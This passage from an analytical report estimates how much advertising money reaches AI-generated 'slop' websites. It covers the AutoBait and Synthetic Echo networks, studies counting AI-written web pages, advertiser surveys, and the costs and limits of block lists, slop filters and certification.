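| Other sites | $1,680 | $96,429 | $98,109 |
| Total | $2,400 | $97,600 | $100,000 |

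Only 38% of the ad money spent on templated sites goes to slop, or 25% using Mobian's estimate of 1.3%. A buyer who blocked every templated site would therefore mostly block clean inventory and would still miss 70% of the slop.

If a templated site is also unknown, the chance that it is slop rises to about 49%. That estimate is too high, because it assumes that templates are no more common on unknown clean sites than on famous ones, and a small blog is surely more likely than a national newspaper to use one.

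Comparing articles across sites is even better. Two recipe blogs with the same layout may only have bought the same design, but 200 blogs with the same articles and pictures are almost certainly connected.

### How the AutoBait network worked

In their report on AutoBait for DoubleVerify's fraud lab, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, described more than 200 sites that each looked like an independent lifestyle blog but all had the same AI-generated articles and images. Axios reported that many of the domains had once belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse.

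The operators had left their content system readable in the sites' JavaScript, the code a website sends to every visitor's browser. The researchers did not say whether this code led them to the network or they found it afterwards. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify exposes AutoBait, an AI slop network costing advertisers millions* argued that without this mistake, the researchers would have had to find patterns in language and behaviour across hundreds of apparently unrelated sites.

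The system worked from a template with a title, a summary length and a number of slides. A language model wrote the slideshow, and a further set of instructions turned each slide into a description for an image generator. The operators wanted alarming, emotional text about concrete things, such as an odd-looking mole, and pictures that could pass for phone snapshots. They specified that some images must "NOT look artificial". The system could also make trivia and personality quizzes of 100 questions each.

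The instructions put the most shocking slides first, probably to keep visitors clicking through to more ads. An AutoBait article had up to 56 slides, with up to eight banner ads on each. Not counting refreshes, a visitor who clicked through to the end passed up to 448 ad slots, compared with at most 24 for one who left after three slides.

The operators' own instructions are unusually good evidence of motive, because investigators normally have to infer a site's purpose from its traffic and ads. DoubleVerify printed the instructions in full, so readers don't have to rely on its description of them. However, its post did not list the domains, which makes the size of the network harder for others to check.

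DoubleVerify used the case to advertise its AI SlopStopper product, which it said already protected its clients from AutoBait. Neither DoubleVerify nor PPC Land named the operators or reported that anyone had taken the sites down. The exposure evidently did not deter others, since monthly ad requests to slop pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026).

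### What a slop page has to earn

DoubleVerify's figure of less than $2.25 for an AutoBait page seems to be for the longest slideshow, since 56 slides at 4 cents each come to $2.24. A 20-slide article would cost 80 cents. The 4 cents is probably the image generator's list price, because DoubleVerify had the operators' code but not their financial records. The figure leaves out the cost of domains, hosting and, above all, attracting visitors.

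At the benchmark's open-marketplace CPM of $3.58, with about 74% of the money reaching the seller, a site earns $2.65 per thousand impressions. The break-even point for a $2.25 page is then

2.25 / (3.58 × 0.741) × 1,000 ≈ 850 impressions

That is 85 visits with ten ads each, if the site pays nothing to attract visitors. Slop sites may need only about 560 impressions, because the study's prices imply a CPM of around $5.46 for slop.

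The cost of visitors changes the result much more. The table shows roughly how many visits a $2.25 page needs at the $3.58 price. The figures for what the owner pays per visitor are invented.

| Ads sold per visit | Free visitors | 2 cents each | 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 345 | never breaks even |
| 20 | 42 | 68 | 740 |
| 40 | 21 | 26 | 40 |

At 5 cents a visitor, going from 20 ads to 40 cuts the number of visits needed from 740 to 40.

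Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* described networks that found cheap visitors by advertising AI companions with suggestive pictures of AI-generated women. People who clicked were sent to paid search results and to low-quality AI pages full of ads from real brands. DoubleVerify counted more than 2 million visits a month to the networks in early 2026.

Cheap articles matter most for pages that few people visit. Suppose a page gets 100 visits, each visitor is shown 40 ads, and the owner pays 5 cents per visitor. The page earns $5.61 after paying for the visitors, so the owner makes $3.36 if the article costs $2.25 but loses about $44 if a writer is paid $50 for it. Julie Weitzner of the ANA similarly said in AdExchanger's *MFA Ad Spend Is Increasing. Is AI Slop to Blame?* that even a little ad money makes it worthwhile to create sites that cost next to nothing.

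Copying lowers the cost further. If all 200 AutoBait sites carried the same $2.25 article, it cost about one cent per site, and each copy needed only four or five impressions to cover that. The writer's $50 article, copied the same way, would cost 25 cents per site. Some of AutoBait's low cost therefore came from publishing each article 200 times, which content farms could do before generative AI.

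The operators may not have become rich. DoubleVerify counted "tens of millions" of impressions but did not report revenue. If that means 20 million to 90 million, advertisers paid between $72,000 and $322,000 at the open-marketplace price, and the operators received between $53,000 and $239,000 before paying for visitors. Reaching the "millions" in PPC Land's headline would take at least 560 million impressions, unless the ads were much more expensive than average. DoubleVerify estimated similar revenue for one of the networks behind the girlfriend ads, in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

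### Fake news brands and real ones

DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (January 2025) described an earlier network, Synthetic Echo, which also had more than 200 sites. Many imitated established news organisations, with names such as "BBC Sportss" and "NBC Sportz", and mixed AI text with articles stolen from real publishers. The network's operators favoured sport because advertisers consider it safer than hard news.

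WIRED looked into the same network and found banner ads served by the ad tech firms Criteo and Sharethrough on many of the sites, and the brands affected included Asana, a maker of office software, according to AdExchanger's *AI Slop Spoofs Popular Sports Sites*. An advertiser that approved sports news as a category without checking individual sites could easily have bought these ads.

Other operators buy established publications. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the technology site Futurism, Dupré and Christian (2026) reported that Brown Brothers Media acquires such publications, on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, and fills them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers. After the reporters began asking questions, the company started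 deleting large amounts of content.

Brown Brothers Media said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. If it sold three ads per page at the benchmark's open-marketplace price, it would earn about $400,000 a month, probably more than AutoBait's operators made in total. The company would have to buy the publications first, but a respected title may come with loyal readers and good search rankings, reducing the need to pay for visitors.

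The case also complicates TAG's finding that known publishers had effectively no slop. A publication can keep its name and its place on an advertiser's approved list after a new owner replaces its writers. TAG did not explain in its press release how it separated known publishers from unknown domains, or whether it checked for changes of ownership.

None of these investigations can be used to estimate how common slop is, because investigators don't find a random sample of networks. AutoBait's operators accidentally published their own instructions, and Synthetic Echo used misspelled names that a reader could recognise. An operator that uses ordinary names and hides its code may never appear in a report, however many sites it runs.

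A count of impressions from one network also doesn't show what share of all impressions that network received. DoubleVerify's 2024 report on the ad market drew on more than a trillion impressions, according to PPC Land, and even 90 million AutoBait impressions would be less than 0.01% of that total. But the total comes from an earlier period, and DoubleVerify did not publish how many impressions it examined while AutoBait was running.

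## Other counts of AI-made pages and why they differ

Several companies and research teams have tried to count AI-made sites or pages across the web. Their results range from about 3,000 sites to a third of everything new online, mostly because they count different things.

### Lists of slop sites

DeepSee's block list held 108,270 domains in May 2025, of which the company classed 96,791 as slop and the rest as ordinary MFA sites. Digiday reported that slop sites had increased 717% over the year, to about eight times their earlier number. That figure probably covers only the slop domains, because the whole list had grown by 532% since June 2024. If so, the list had about 11,850 slop domains a year earlier.

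In 2026 Digiday reported a newer DeepSee count of 243,853 domains, including 221,194 slop domains. The number of slop domains had grown by 129% in about a year, down from 717% the year before. But DeepSee had added more of them, about 124,000 compared with 85,000.

DeepSee's block list grows when DeepSee searches harder as well as when people create more sites, and it may include abandoned sites, so its length isn't a reliable count of active sites. Most of the listed sites also seem to sell little or no ad space to large advertisers. The 11,552 slop domains in the TAG study equal about 12% of the number on DeepSee's list the previous May.

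NewsGuard has a far shorter list of 3,006 AI content farms, which includes only news and information sites. NewsGuard says the list more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even 300 a month would add 3,600 sites in a year, more than the whole list, so the pace must have picked up recently. Operators may be creating sites faster, or NewsGuard's new automated system, which uses Pangram's detector, may be finding more of them.

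DoubleVerify publishes growth rates. Flynn and Fischer reported that the company found more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per slop site therefore fell by at least a fifth.

DoubleVerify counted 184 million ad requests to slop pages in January 2026 and 834 million in September. Each request is an exchange's offer to sell an ad slot, not an ad that ran. Many requests attract no buyer, and a slot offered on several exchanges can produce several requests. If every September request had led to a sale at the benchmark's open-marketplace price of $3.58 per thousand, advertisers would have paid about $3 million that month.

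DoubleVerify's total for January is surprisingly low. By DeepSee's count, the benchmark's advertisers spent $815,000 on slop in the first quarter, which would buy about 50 million impressions a month at a CPM of $5.46. That is more than a quarter of DoubleVerify's total, yet these advertisers account for less than 1% of the market. DoubleVerify must have seen only part of the market's requests or used a narrower definition of slop, so its data is more useful for judging growth than the total amount of slop.

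### How much new text comes from AI

Academic researchers have mostly measured AI text, whether or not it is slop. The best-known estimate, from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), is that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and aimed for 10,000 pages a month. They took one page per site and used the first copy the Archive had saved. They extracted the longest paragraph from each page, discarded any that had fewer than 100 words or weren't in English, and ran the rest through Pangram v3, the most consistent of four detectors they had tested. "Newly published websites" is a loose description of this sample, since an old site could enter it with a new page. A single paragraph also can't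 show whether AI wrote the rest of the site.

The researchers then tested whether the web changed in months with more AI text. Pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other pages. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and factual errors or a more uniform writing style.

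The result on errors is weak evidence that AI text is accurate. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, with some overlap, so they covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month. With so few articles, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. The finding on similarity is more relevant to slop, because TAG's definition mentions originality but not accuracy.

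*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used a stricter test, counting only sites where AI had written most of the text. It scored 15 pages from each site with the free detector Binoculars and classified the site from the spread of its scores. Using several pages makes one wrong score matter less. In tests, the method mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites.

By this measure, AI dominated 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025. The share fell to 20.9% for early 2026, but the drop may not be real. The method missed all 67 sites that the researchers built with a newer version of a commercial AI website builder, so they treat their figures as lower bounds.

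The method may also push the share up by excluding sites with little English prose. Only about 9% of the sampled sites had 15 pages with enough of it to analyse. A recipe farm with thousands of articles would be included, but not a pizzeria's site with just a menu and a phone number.

The two studies' estimates for early 2025, 25% and 35%, are compatible because a site can have one AI-assisted page even if AI didn't write most of the site. A 2025 study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, cited by He and Govindan, used a looser test and found AI content on 74% of new pages.

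Counting sites can also give a very different picture from counting pages. In He and Govindan's data, the largest group of AI sites with a shared owner had 18 sites but more than 290,000 posts. The sites covered subjects such as recipes and home decoration, and each credited all its articles to one fictitious author.

### New pages and all pages

The share of AI text is much lower when researchers include older pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), sampled 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 snapshot by Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of all the pages, and on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

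Both percentages can be right if about a quarter of the pages date from after the release. However, the 35% is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's description of its methods. News articles and blog posts usually have dates, but a plumber's home page often doesn't.

Like Pew, Visokay and colleagues used Common Crawl and the open version of Pangram, but they estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, more than three times Pew's figure. They corrected for AI text that detectors miss and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the archive. These two differences don't fully explain the higher estimate. If the detector missed 28% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, Pew's 10% would become about 13%. Even if all of those AI pages were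 long enough to be included in Visokay and colleagues' study, they would make up only 22% of the remaining pages.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the detector's settings. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's early samples, so they seem to have set it to flag text more readily. Pew also analysed the full text of each page, probably including menus and footers, which could hide signs of AI in the article itself. But Pew got similar results from Pangram's commercial detector, which rarely flags human writing as AI, and this supports its lower figure. The share of English pages with AI text is plausibly anywhere between the two estimates.

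The difference between new and existing pages also explains why one study can find a plateau while another finds faster growth. Visokay and colleagues report that the marketing firm Graphite found AI's share of newly published English articles roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Their own estimate of AI's share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year before that. Even when AI's share of new articles is steady, its share of all pages rises, because the new articles are added to a web written mostly by people.

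The table compares the main counts.

| What the count covers | Source | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slop domains on a block list | DeepSee, in Digiday | 221,194 | 2026 |
| AI content farms in news | NewsGuard | 3,006 | 2026 |
| New sites with mostly AI text | He and Govindan | 20.9% | Early 2026 |
| New pages, one per site, with AI or AI-assisted text | Dolezal and colleagues | About 35% | Mid-2025 |
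| English pages of any age | Bestvater and colleagues | 10% | July 2026 |
| Longer pages of any age, all languages | Visokay and colleagues | About 24% | August 2026 |
| Ad requests to slop pages | DoubleVerify, in Flynn and Fischer | 834 million a month | September 2026 |
| Web impressions on slop | Calculated from TAG's prices | About 1.1% to 2.0% | Early 2026 |
| Web ad spending on slop | TAG | 1.3% to 2.4% | Early 2026 |

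### Why so little ad money reaches slop

AI can write a third of new pages while slop receives about 2% of ad spending, partly because most AI text isn't slop. He and Govindan found that many AI-dominated sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, which want customers to book appointments. Established publishers use AI too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that about 9% of 186,000 newspaper articles from summer 2025 were partly or fully AI-generated. This is compatible with TAG's finding of "effectively zero" slop on known publishers, because TAG's definition of slop exempts AI-supported editorial work.

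Some sites that look like slop earn their money from sources other than ads. The 32 near-identical sites that He and Govindan describe were full of generic articles but had no ads or affiliate links, so they would not appear in a study of ad spending. All 32 linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links that raise their search rankings.

A lack of ads is at most a partial explanation, however. AI-dominated sites were more likely than other sites to use AdSense, Google's ad service for website owners (16.9% versus 12.1%). They were less likely to use four ad companies that are more selective or run more advanced auctions, and that earn publishers the most (3.7% versus 6.3%).

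Judging by links, AI text is also most common on less-visited sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group and 11.6% in the highest. The two lowest groups, which include businesses such as a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021.

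Links are only a rough guide to visits, and search results give a different impression. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify consisted mostly of AI-generated content. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44% of the searches. The median position of these sites was 12, compared with 11 for other sites. How-to advice is a common subject for slop, so other searches might turn up fewer of these sites, but the results show that slop sites can reach readers without buying traffic.

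About two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites in these results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023, so a count of new websites would miss them. Some had taken over an unused address, and others had switched from human writing to AI.

The concentration of ad spending is probably a bigger reason for the gap. Around the time of the ANA's 2023 study, Digiday reported a Jounce Media finding that 100 publishers received 80% of programmatic ad money. If that is still true of web spending and those publishers have no slop, all the money spent on slop would be in the other 20% and would make up between 6.5% and 12% of it. That range is much closer to the counts of pages.

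These differences don't have to be extreme to produce the result. Suppose 240 of every 1,000 pages with ads contain AI text, a fifth of those 240 are slop, and a slop page shows half as many ads in total as an average page. Slop would then account for about 2.5% of impressions. (The fifth and the half are invented.)

### Social video

TAG calls social media platforms the "primary and most rapidly growing" setting for slop, but its study didn't measure spending there. Its evidence in the press release is one unnamed vendor's estimate that 25% to 40% of social video inventory is "misaligned", with slop making up a large and growing share.

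TAG doesn't define "misaligned", but the word presumably covers any video that doesn't suit an advertiser, including human-made videos about violence or politics. If slop made up half of the misaligned videos, it would be 13% to 20% of the inventory. Misaligned videos may also account for a smaller share of spending than of inventory, because advertisers may pay less for the worst videos or avoid them. Multiplying the vendor's range by the $117.7 billion that US social advertising brought in during 2025 would give $29 billion to $47 billion, but the $117.7 billion covers much more than video.

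The one direct measurement for YouTube comes from Kapwing, a video-editing software company. It found that 20% of the content YouTube showed to new accounts was "low-quality AI video", according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026), which summarises a BBC article. Kapwing's figure is closer to TAG's idea of slop than the vendor's is, because it counts only videos that are both AI-made and low quality.

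New accounts are unusual, however, because YouTube has no viewing history for them and may recommend whatever holds new viewers' attention. Someone who has watched woodworking videos for five years could see far less slop, or far more after clicking on a few AI videos. The 20% also counts only what YouTube showed, not how long people watched or which ads they saw. Still, some AI channels earn millions of dollars a year from views.

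YouTube's chief executive has said that more than a million channels used the company's AI tools in December 2025. That figure includes people who used a tool once to improve a video they had filmed themselves. It measures how widely creators have adopted AI, so it can't confirm or contradict Kapwing's result.

A fair comparison with the web study would need the platforms' records of individual ad impressions and a judgement of whether each video is slop. Without these, slop's share of social ad spending is unknown. It could well be higher than on the web, because a platform's recommendations can bring a new video a large audience without its maker paying for visitors.

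### Growth since the first quarter of 2026

The study's percentages come from January to March 2026, and DoubleVerify's data suggests that slop has grown quickly since then. If ad requests to slop pages rose at a steady rate from January to September, they increased by about 21% a month, and September's total was 3.7 times the monthly average for the first quarter. If spending on slop had grown at the same rate while other web spending stayed flat, slop's share of web spending would have reached roughly 5% to 8% by September.

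That is probably too high. Advertisers don't have to buy the extra slots, and many use block lists. DoubleVerify may also have become better at recognising slop or gained access to more requests, and either would raise its count even if the web hadn't changed. The ANA's second-quarter results also showed no jump in MFA spending, though they are coarse.

AI text as a whole has grown far more slowly than the ad requests DoubleVerify counted. At the average rate Visokay and colleagues found, its share of pages would have risen by about 3 percentage points between March and August, from roughly 21% to 24%. If the growth in requests is real, it must come mainly from operators selling more ads or attracting more visitors, not from a general surge in AI writing.

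The fivefold rise in slop sites is even weaker evidence of what happened after March, because it compares the second quarter of 2026 with the second quarter of 2025. Much of the increase probably took place before the study's data ended, and the 1.3% to 2.4% range already reflects that part.

Slop's share of spending is therefore more likely to have risen than fallen since March, but the available data can't show by how much. Fiducia could measure the change by repeating the analysis on third-quarter records, if DeepSee and Mobian also classified the sites that had appeared since then.

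## What advertisers, vendors and publishers have done

Advertisers have said in large polls that AI slop worries them, but the polls did not track what they buy. Several companies now sell ways to avoid slop.

### What the surveys asked

The biggest survey, DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026), covers 22,000 consumers and 2,020 marketers. According to PPC Land (2026), Sapio Research carried out the interviews in February 2026 for DoubleVerify, which sells a slop filter.

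Among the marketers, 53% were somewhat or very concerned about ads appearing beside low-quality AI content, and 45% about ads appearing beside high-quality AI content. DoubleVerify concluded that people react more to the quality of AI content than to the use of AI. The marketers' answers support this only weakly, since quality made a difference of just 8 percentage points. In Asia-Pacific the difference was 17 points, according to AdNews' *Australian consumers dislike brands next to AI slop* (2026).

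PPC Land reported on a separate survey of media experts in which 61% were excited about AI in digital media and the chance to advertise beside AI content, while 53% called such placement a top challenge for 2026, so at least 14% must have given both answers.

DoubleVerify found that 42% of consumers worldwide said they would think less of a brand that used low-quality or "uncanny" AI in its own ads. This figure is easy to misuse because it doesn't cover reactions to the pages around the ads. DoubleVerify also asked about ads beside "low-quality or spam-like AI-generated content", in the words of Marketing-Interactive's *Is your brand caught in the AI slop?* (2026). In Asia-Pacific, 42% said this placement would make them feel negative about the brand and 29% said positive. The figures were 52% and 16% in Australia, and 49% and 23% in Singapore. EMARKETER's *Quality of AI outputs in creative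 can influence trust* gives 43% negative, probably for North America.

It is hard to see why 29% of people would like a brand more for advertising beside spam. Many of them probably answered without picturing a real page, so the 42% figure may be unreliable too.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 307 US consumers and found that 49% thought generative AI had made content worse. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be almost 6 points either way.

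The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), which helped set up TAG, surveyed ad buyers for a September update to its US forecast. The challenge they named most often, at 44%, was adapting to changes in consumer behaviour such as AI-driven search, according to MediaPost's *IAB Revises Ad Forecast, Shows Growth For Most Media* (2026). MediaPost described slop as a further worry, especially for small and medium-sized businesses, but gave no percentage for it. *Ad Buyers Now Rank 'AI Slop' A Top Concern, Study Shows* (Coats, 2026), however, placed slop alongside AI search as the top challenge.

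The IAB's January survey had 205 respondents, about half of them at agencies, according to EMARKETER's *Automated Ad Buying Ranks Near Top of Advertisers' Concerns and Challenges* (2026). If the September survey was about as large, 44% of its respondents would be about 90 people.

The same update raised the 2026 growth forecast for social media advertising from 14.6% to 16.5%. TAG says slop is growing fastest on social media, so buyers' worries about slop have evidently not stopped them from spending more there.

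### Why dislike is not a lost sale

In DoubleVerify's survey, 56% of consumers said they could not consistently identify AI-generated content. DoubleVerify (2026), working with the polling firm YouGov, also found that fewer than half of UK consumers thought they could identify it.

The March 2026 study by Zefr and Omnicom Media's research arm also found that people mistook human-made content for AI. BriefGlance put the figure at 32% but gave no sample size, and it could mean 32% of respondents or 32% of their guesses. Either way, an advertiser that buys space only on human-made pages could still get some of the blame for appearing beside AI.

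The study also found that 81% of consumers considered at least one category of AI content inappropriate for advertising. That threshold is easy to meet, because someone who objected only to sexualised deepfakes would count.

The shoe company loses a sale to slop only if a shopper recognises the page as slop, remembers whose ad was on it, and buys other shoes because of it. Suppose 1,000 people see the ad on a slop page. If 30% of them recognise the page as junk and 20% of those remember the ad (both percentages are invented), that leaves 60 people. At the Asia-Pacific rates, 25 of them would think less of the company and 17 would think more of it. Some of the 25 would buy the shoes anyway.

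In the Zefr study, 41% of respondents said they felt more positive about a brand when the AI content beside its ad was clearly labelled. But labelling the ads themselves as AI-made cuts clicks by a third, according to MediaPost's *IAB* (2026). Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* cites research from NYU Stern and Emory University that puts the loss of effectiveness at up to 31.5%. These results don't strictly conflict, because one concerns labels on the surrounding content and the others concern labels on the ads, but they suggest that advertisers should test what people do before relying on what they say they would do.

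### What the study recommends, and what avoiding slop is worth

TAG advises advertisers to ask verification firms whether their invalid-traffic and viewability measures can separate slop from other AI content. They usually can't, because neither measure is based on a page's content. A more useful question would be how often a firm's slop label is wrong.

TAG also tells advertisers to look more closely at smaller and native-ad exchanges, and at their use of suppression lists (block lists) against long-tail sites. On the study's download page, it advises buyers to "curate supply paths", meaning to choose the exchanges and resellers they buy through. TAG says publishers should be open about their use of AI, use it responsibly and get independent certification.

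The study names a certificate from the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) as an example. AAM went a little further in its own summary and urged advertisers to push their media partners towards programmes such as its own.

The press release doesn't estimate what any of these steps costs, but the study's figures can be used to work out the most that an advertiser should pay. If a filter charges for every thousand impressions it checks, then

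highest worthwhile fee = slop's share of spending × CPM

The table uses $3.33, the average CPM in the spending Mobian examined. It assumes that the filter catches all slop, that ads on slop pages are worthless, and that they do the brand no other harm. The last column is for an advertiser whose MFA list already catches 88% of slop.

| Slop's share of spending | Highest fee without an MFA list | Highest fee with a good MFA list |
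|---|---|---|
| 0.11% (lowest advertiser) | 0.4 cents | less than 0.1 cents |
| 1.3% (Mobian) | 4.3 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 2.4% (DeepSee) | 8.0 cents | 1.0 cent |
| 13.84% (highest advertiser) | 46 cents | 5.5 cents |

Most advertisers should therefore start with an MFA list and measure how much slop they still buy before paying for anything else. A separate slop filter makes much more sense for an advertiser near the top of the range.

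### Approved lists, block lists and waiting periods

With an approved list, the advertiser's demand-side platform (DSP) bids only on sites chosen in advance, so a new slop site is excluded from the day it opens. The advertiser doesn't lose much volume either. In the ANA's 2023 study, the average advertiser used 44,000 sites, but the biggest 3,000 carried 86% of impressions.

The main expense is the staff time spent choosing and rechecking the sites. An approved site can change hands, as the publications bought by Brown Brothers Media did, and an advertiser that doesn't review its list will keep paying the new owner. Ads bought through resellers or broad private deals can also run on sites that aren't on the list.

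A block list instead lets the DSP buy anywhere except on the listed sites. This preserves more choice and lets unknown publishers earn money by default, but the list is always out of date. DeepSee added about 124,000 slop domains to its list in roughly a year, or about 340 a day. An advertiser that updates its copy weekly could be missing up to 2,400 of them. Most of those would never have carried its ads, but the advertiser can't know in advance which ones would.

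An advertiser could also refuse to buy on any domain until it has been selling ads for, say, 90 days. The rule costs almost nothing to run. A slop site that lasts a year would lose a quarter of its selling time, and the people who maintain block lists would have three months to find it. But AutoBait's operators used old domains whose registrations had lapsed, so a rule based on domain age would have let many of their sites through. A better rule would restart the 90 days whenever a site adds new seller accounts to its ads.txt file, which often happens when a site changes owner. Honest new sites would also have to wait, and a start-up newsroom may not have enough savings to last three months.

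### Avoiding exchanges with more slop

TAG found that slop made up 4% to 8% of what it measured on smaller and native-ad exchanges, but leaving them may lower an advertiser's overall slop rate only modestly. If these exchanges handle 10% of its spending at a slop rate of 6%, and the rest goes to large exchanges with a rate of 2.0%, moving that 10% to the large exchanges lowers the overall rate from 2.4% to 2.0%. This avoids about a sixth of the advertiser's slop, and 94% of the money moved had been going to pages that weren't slop.

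A buyer that drops one exchange may still buy ads on the slop pages through other exchanges, so it has to block the pages as well.

### Slop filters

Integral Ad Science (IAS) opened a test version of its filter in April 2026 and made it generally available in late May, according to PPC Land. These filters label each page or site. If the DSP receives the label before the auction, it can decline to bid. If the check comes after the purchase, the verification firm can still stop the ad from appearing, but by then the advertiser has usually paid for the space.

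IAS's filter at first covered only English text on the open web, so it did not cover Spanish-language recipe farms or AI-made videos on social platforms. Site operators can also rewrite their text to get past a detector, and filters wrongly flag some good pages. Mobian had people check its flags for the study, but people can't check pages during an ad auction, which lasts a fraction of a second.

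DoubleVerify said its SlopStopper "blocked or monitored" more than 500 million impressions in North America and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first half of 2026. "Monitored" ads may have run, so the number the tool stopped could be much smaller. At the $3 CPM DoubleVerify uses to estimate waste, 500 million impressions are worth $1.5 million, about 0.5% of the lowest rough estimate for half a year of slop spending worldwide ($300 million). The comparison is a little unfair to DoubleVerify, because its count excludes slop that clients avoided before the auction.

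Blocking by subject is a poor substitute for a filter. In North America, DoubleVerify found the most slop in violence, travel and vehicle disasters, while TAG's list of common subjects includes parenting, recipes and hairstyles. Only travel is on both lists. An advertiser that blocked all of these subjects would lose a large part of the web and still miss some slop.

### The AAM certificate

AAM's Ethical AI Certification is for publishers that want to show buyers how they govern their use of AI. AAM bases it on eight "pillars" and includes it in its paid membership. In July 2025, IAS, a verification vendor rather than a publisher, became the first company to receive it.

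The certificate covers a company's policies and how it applies them, but TAG defines slop by what a page offers its readers. A publisher with careful AI policies could still run dull articles, and a good local blogger may have no written policy.

The certificate's bigger weakness is probably that it would be most informative for unknown sites, whose owners are least likely to have the money or staff to get one. It adds little to what buyers already believe about known publishers, since TAG found effectively no slop on their sites. Until many small sites hold the certificate, buyers shouldn't treat its absence as a warning sign.

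### Platforms and exchanges since July

TAG said in July that social platforms were introducing policies on slop and ways to identify it, but did not name any platform. According to BriefGlance, TikTok and YouTube had begun by March to require creators to disclose content they had made or significantly altered with AI, and Meta was expanding its own AI labels. Disclosure identifies a video as AI-made but doesn't indicate its quality, and it depends on the honesty of people who post slop for money.

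Google and the large exchanges do not appear to have announced new rules against slop websites since the study came out, although they may have removed sites without publicity. Google could act directly against many of these sites because it runs AdSense, which AI-dominated sites use more often than other sites do. Flynn and Fischer reported that DoubleVerify's monthly count of ad requests to slop pages kept rising until at least September, so any action the exchanges took did not stop the growth in supply.

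Exchanges also earn money from slop. Their fees took about 12% of spending in the benchmark for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would earn roughly $70 million to $170 million a year from the $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion that, by a rough estimate, is spent on slop worldwide. Split among all the exchanges, that may be too little for any of them to defend slop, but it gives them little reason to remove it quickly.

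### Whether the remedies work

The most encouraging evidence is the steep fall in MFA sites' share of the benchmark's spending after the ANA's 2023 study. KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), an unsigned article on a marketing blog, attributes the fall to buyers getting records of where their ads had run, reading them and excluding the bad sites. That is plausible, because the ANA had published an embarrassing number and excluding sites was cheap.

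But the ANA did not follow a fixed group of companies, so the 21 active advertisers in its mid-2025 benchmark were not necessarily the same 21 as in the 2023 study. KampaignLab points out that they also chose to take part. Some of the fall may have happened because careful advertisers joined and careless ones stayed away.

Fiducia could test this with the advertisers that joined in early 2026. If seeing the records leads companies to cut MFA spending, the share of newcomers' spending that goes to MFA sites should fall over their first few quarters, while long-standing members' share stays about the same.

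Reducing MFA spending also didn't immediately improve value. According to the ANA, MFA took only 0.4% of spending in the benchmark by the end of 2025, but 36.3% of spending reached impressions that passed every test, barely above the 36.0% in 2023. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the benchmark had added connected television in the meantime. Other losses had replaced MFA, mainly ads that nobody could see or measure. The share of spending that passed every test then rose in the next two quarters, mostly because viewability improved.

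The ANA also argues that buying on fewer sites helps. In the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of its advertisers used about half as many domains and apps as the worse half. But the better half's MFA share in the cost waterfall was slightly higher, at 1.1% compared with 0.8%, and the two shares remain close after correcting for the order of the waterfall's tests.

The better half's advantage in media quality came entirely from losing less of its spending to unmeasurable ads (13.3 points less) and unviewable ones (6.7 points less). Slop does well on viewability, so this comparison gives almost no evidence that a shorter list of sites reduces slop.

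The ANA also sorted the advertisers by the share of their spending that reached good impressions, not by the number of sites they used. Both measures could depend on a third factor, such as the skill of the buying team. A better comparison would measure how slop spending changed after advertisers cut their list of sites.

The size of the advantage also varies by quarter. In the first quarter, the worse half paid $11.58 more than the better half per thousand good impressions. In the second quarter it paid only $1.86 more, according to the ANA, although the better half still used about 19,000 fewer domains and apps.

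The ANA's success story is Kimberly-Clark, which reduced its TrueCPM by 31.4% and got 45.7% more good impressions per dollar. Both figures describe the same result, since 1 / (1 − 0.314) is about 1.46. The ANA's announcement doesn't give the period or compare the company with similar advertisers. Across the benchmark, TrueCPM fell by 49% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so Kimberly-Clark's drop could be better or worse than average.

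The vendor DoubleVerify reported a fraud rate of 0.6% for campaigns with its protection and 2.8% for those without it. DoubleVerify did not assign the protection at random, and the companies that pay for it may also choose better sites, which could explain part of the difference.

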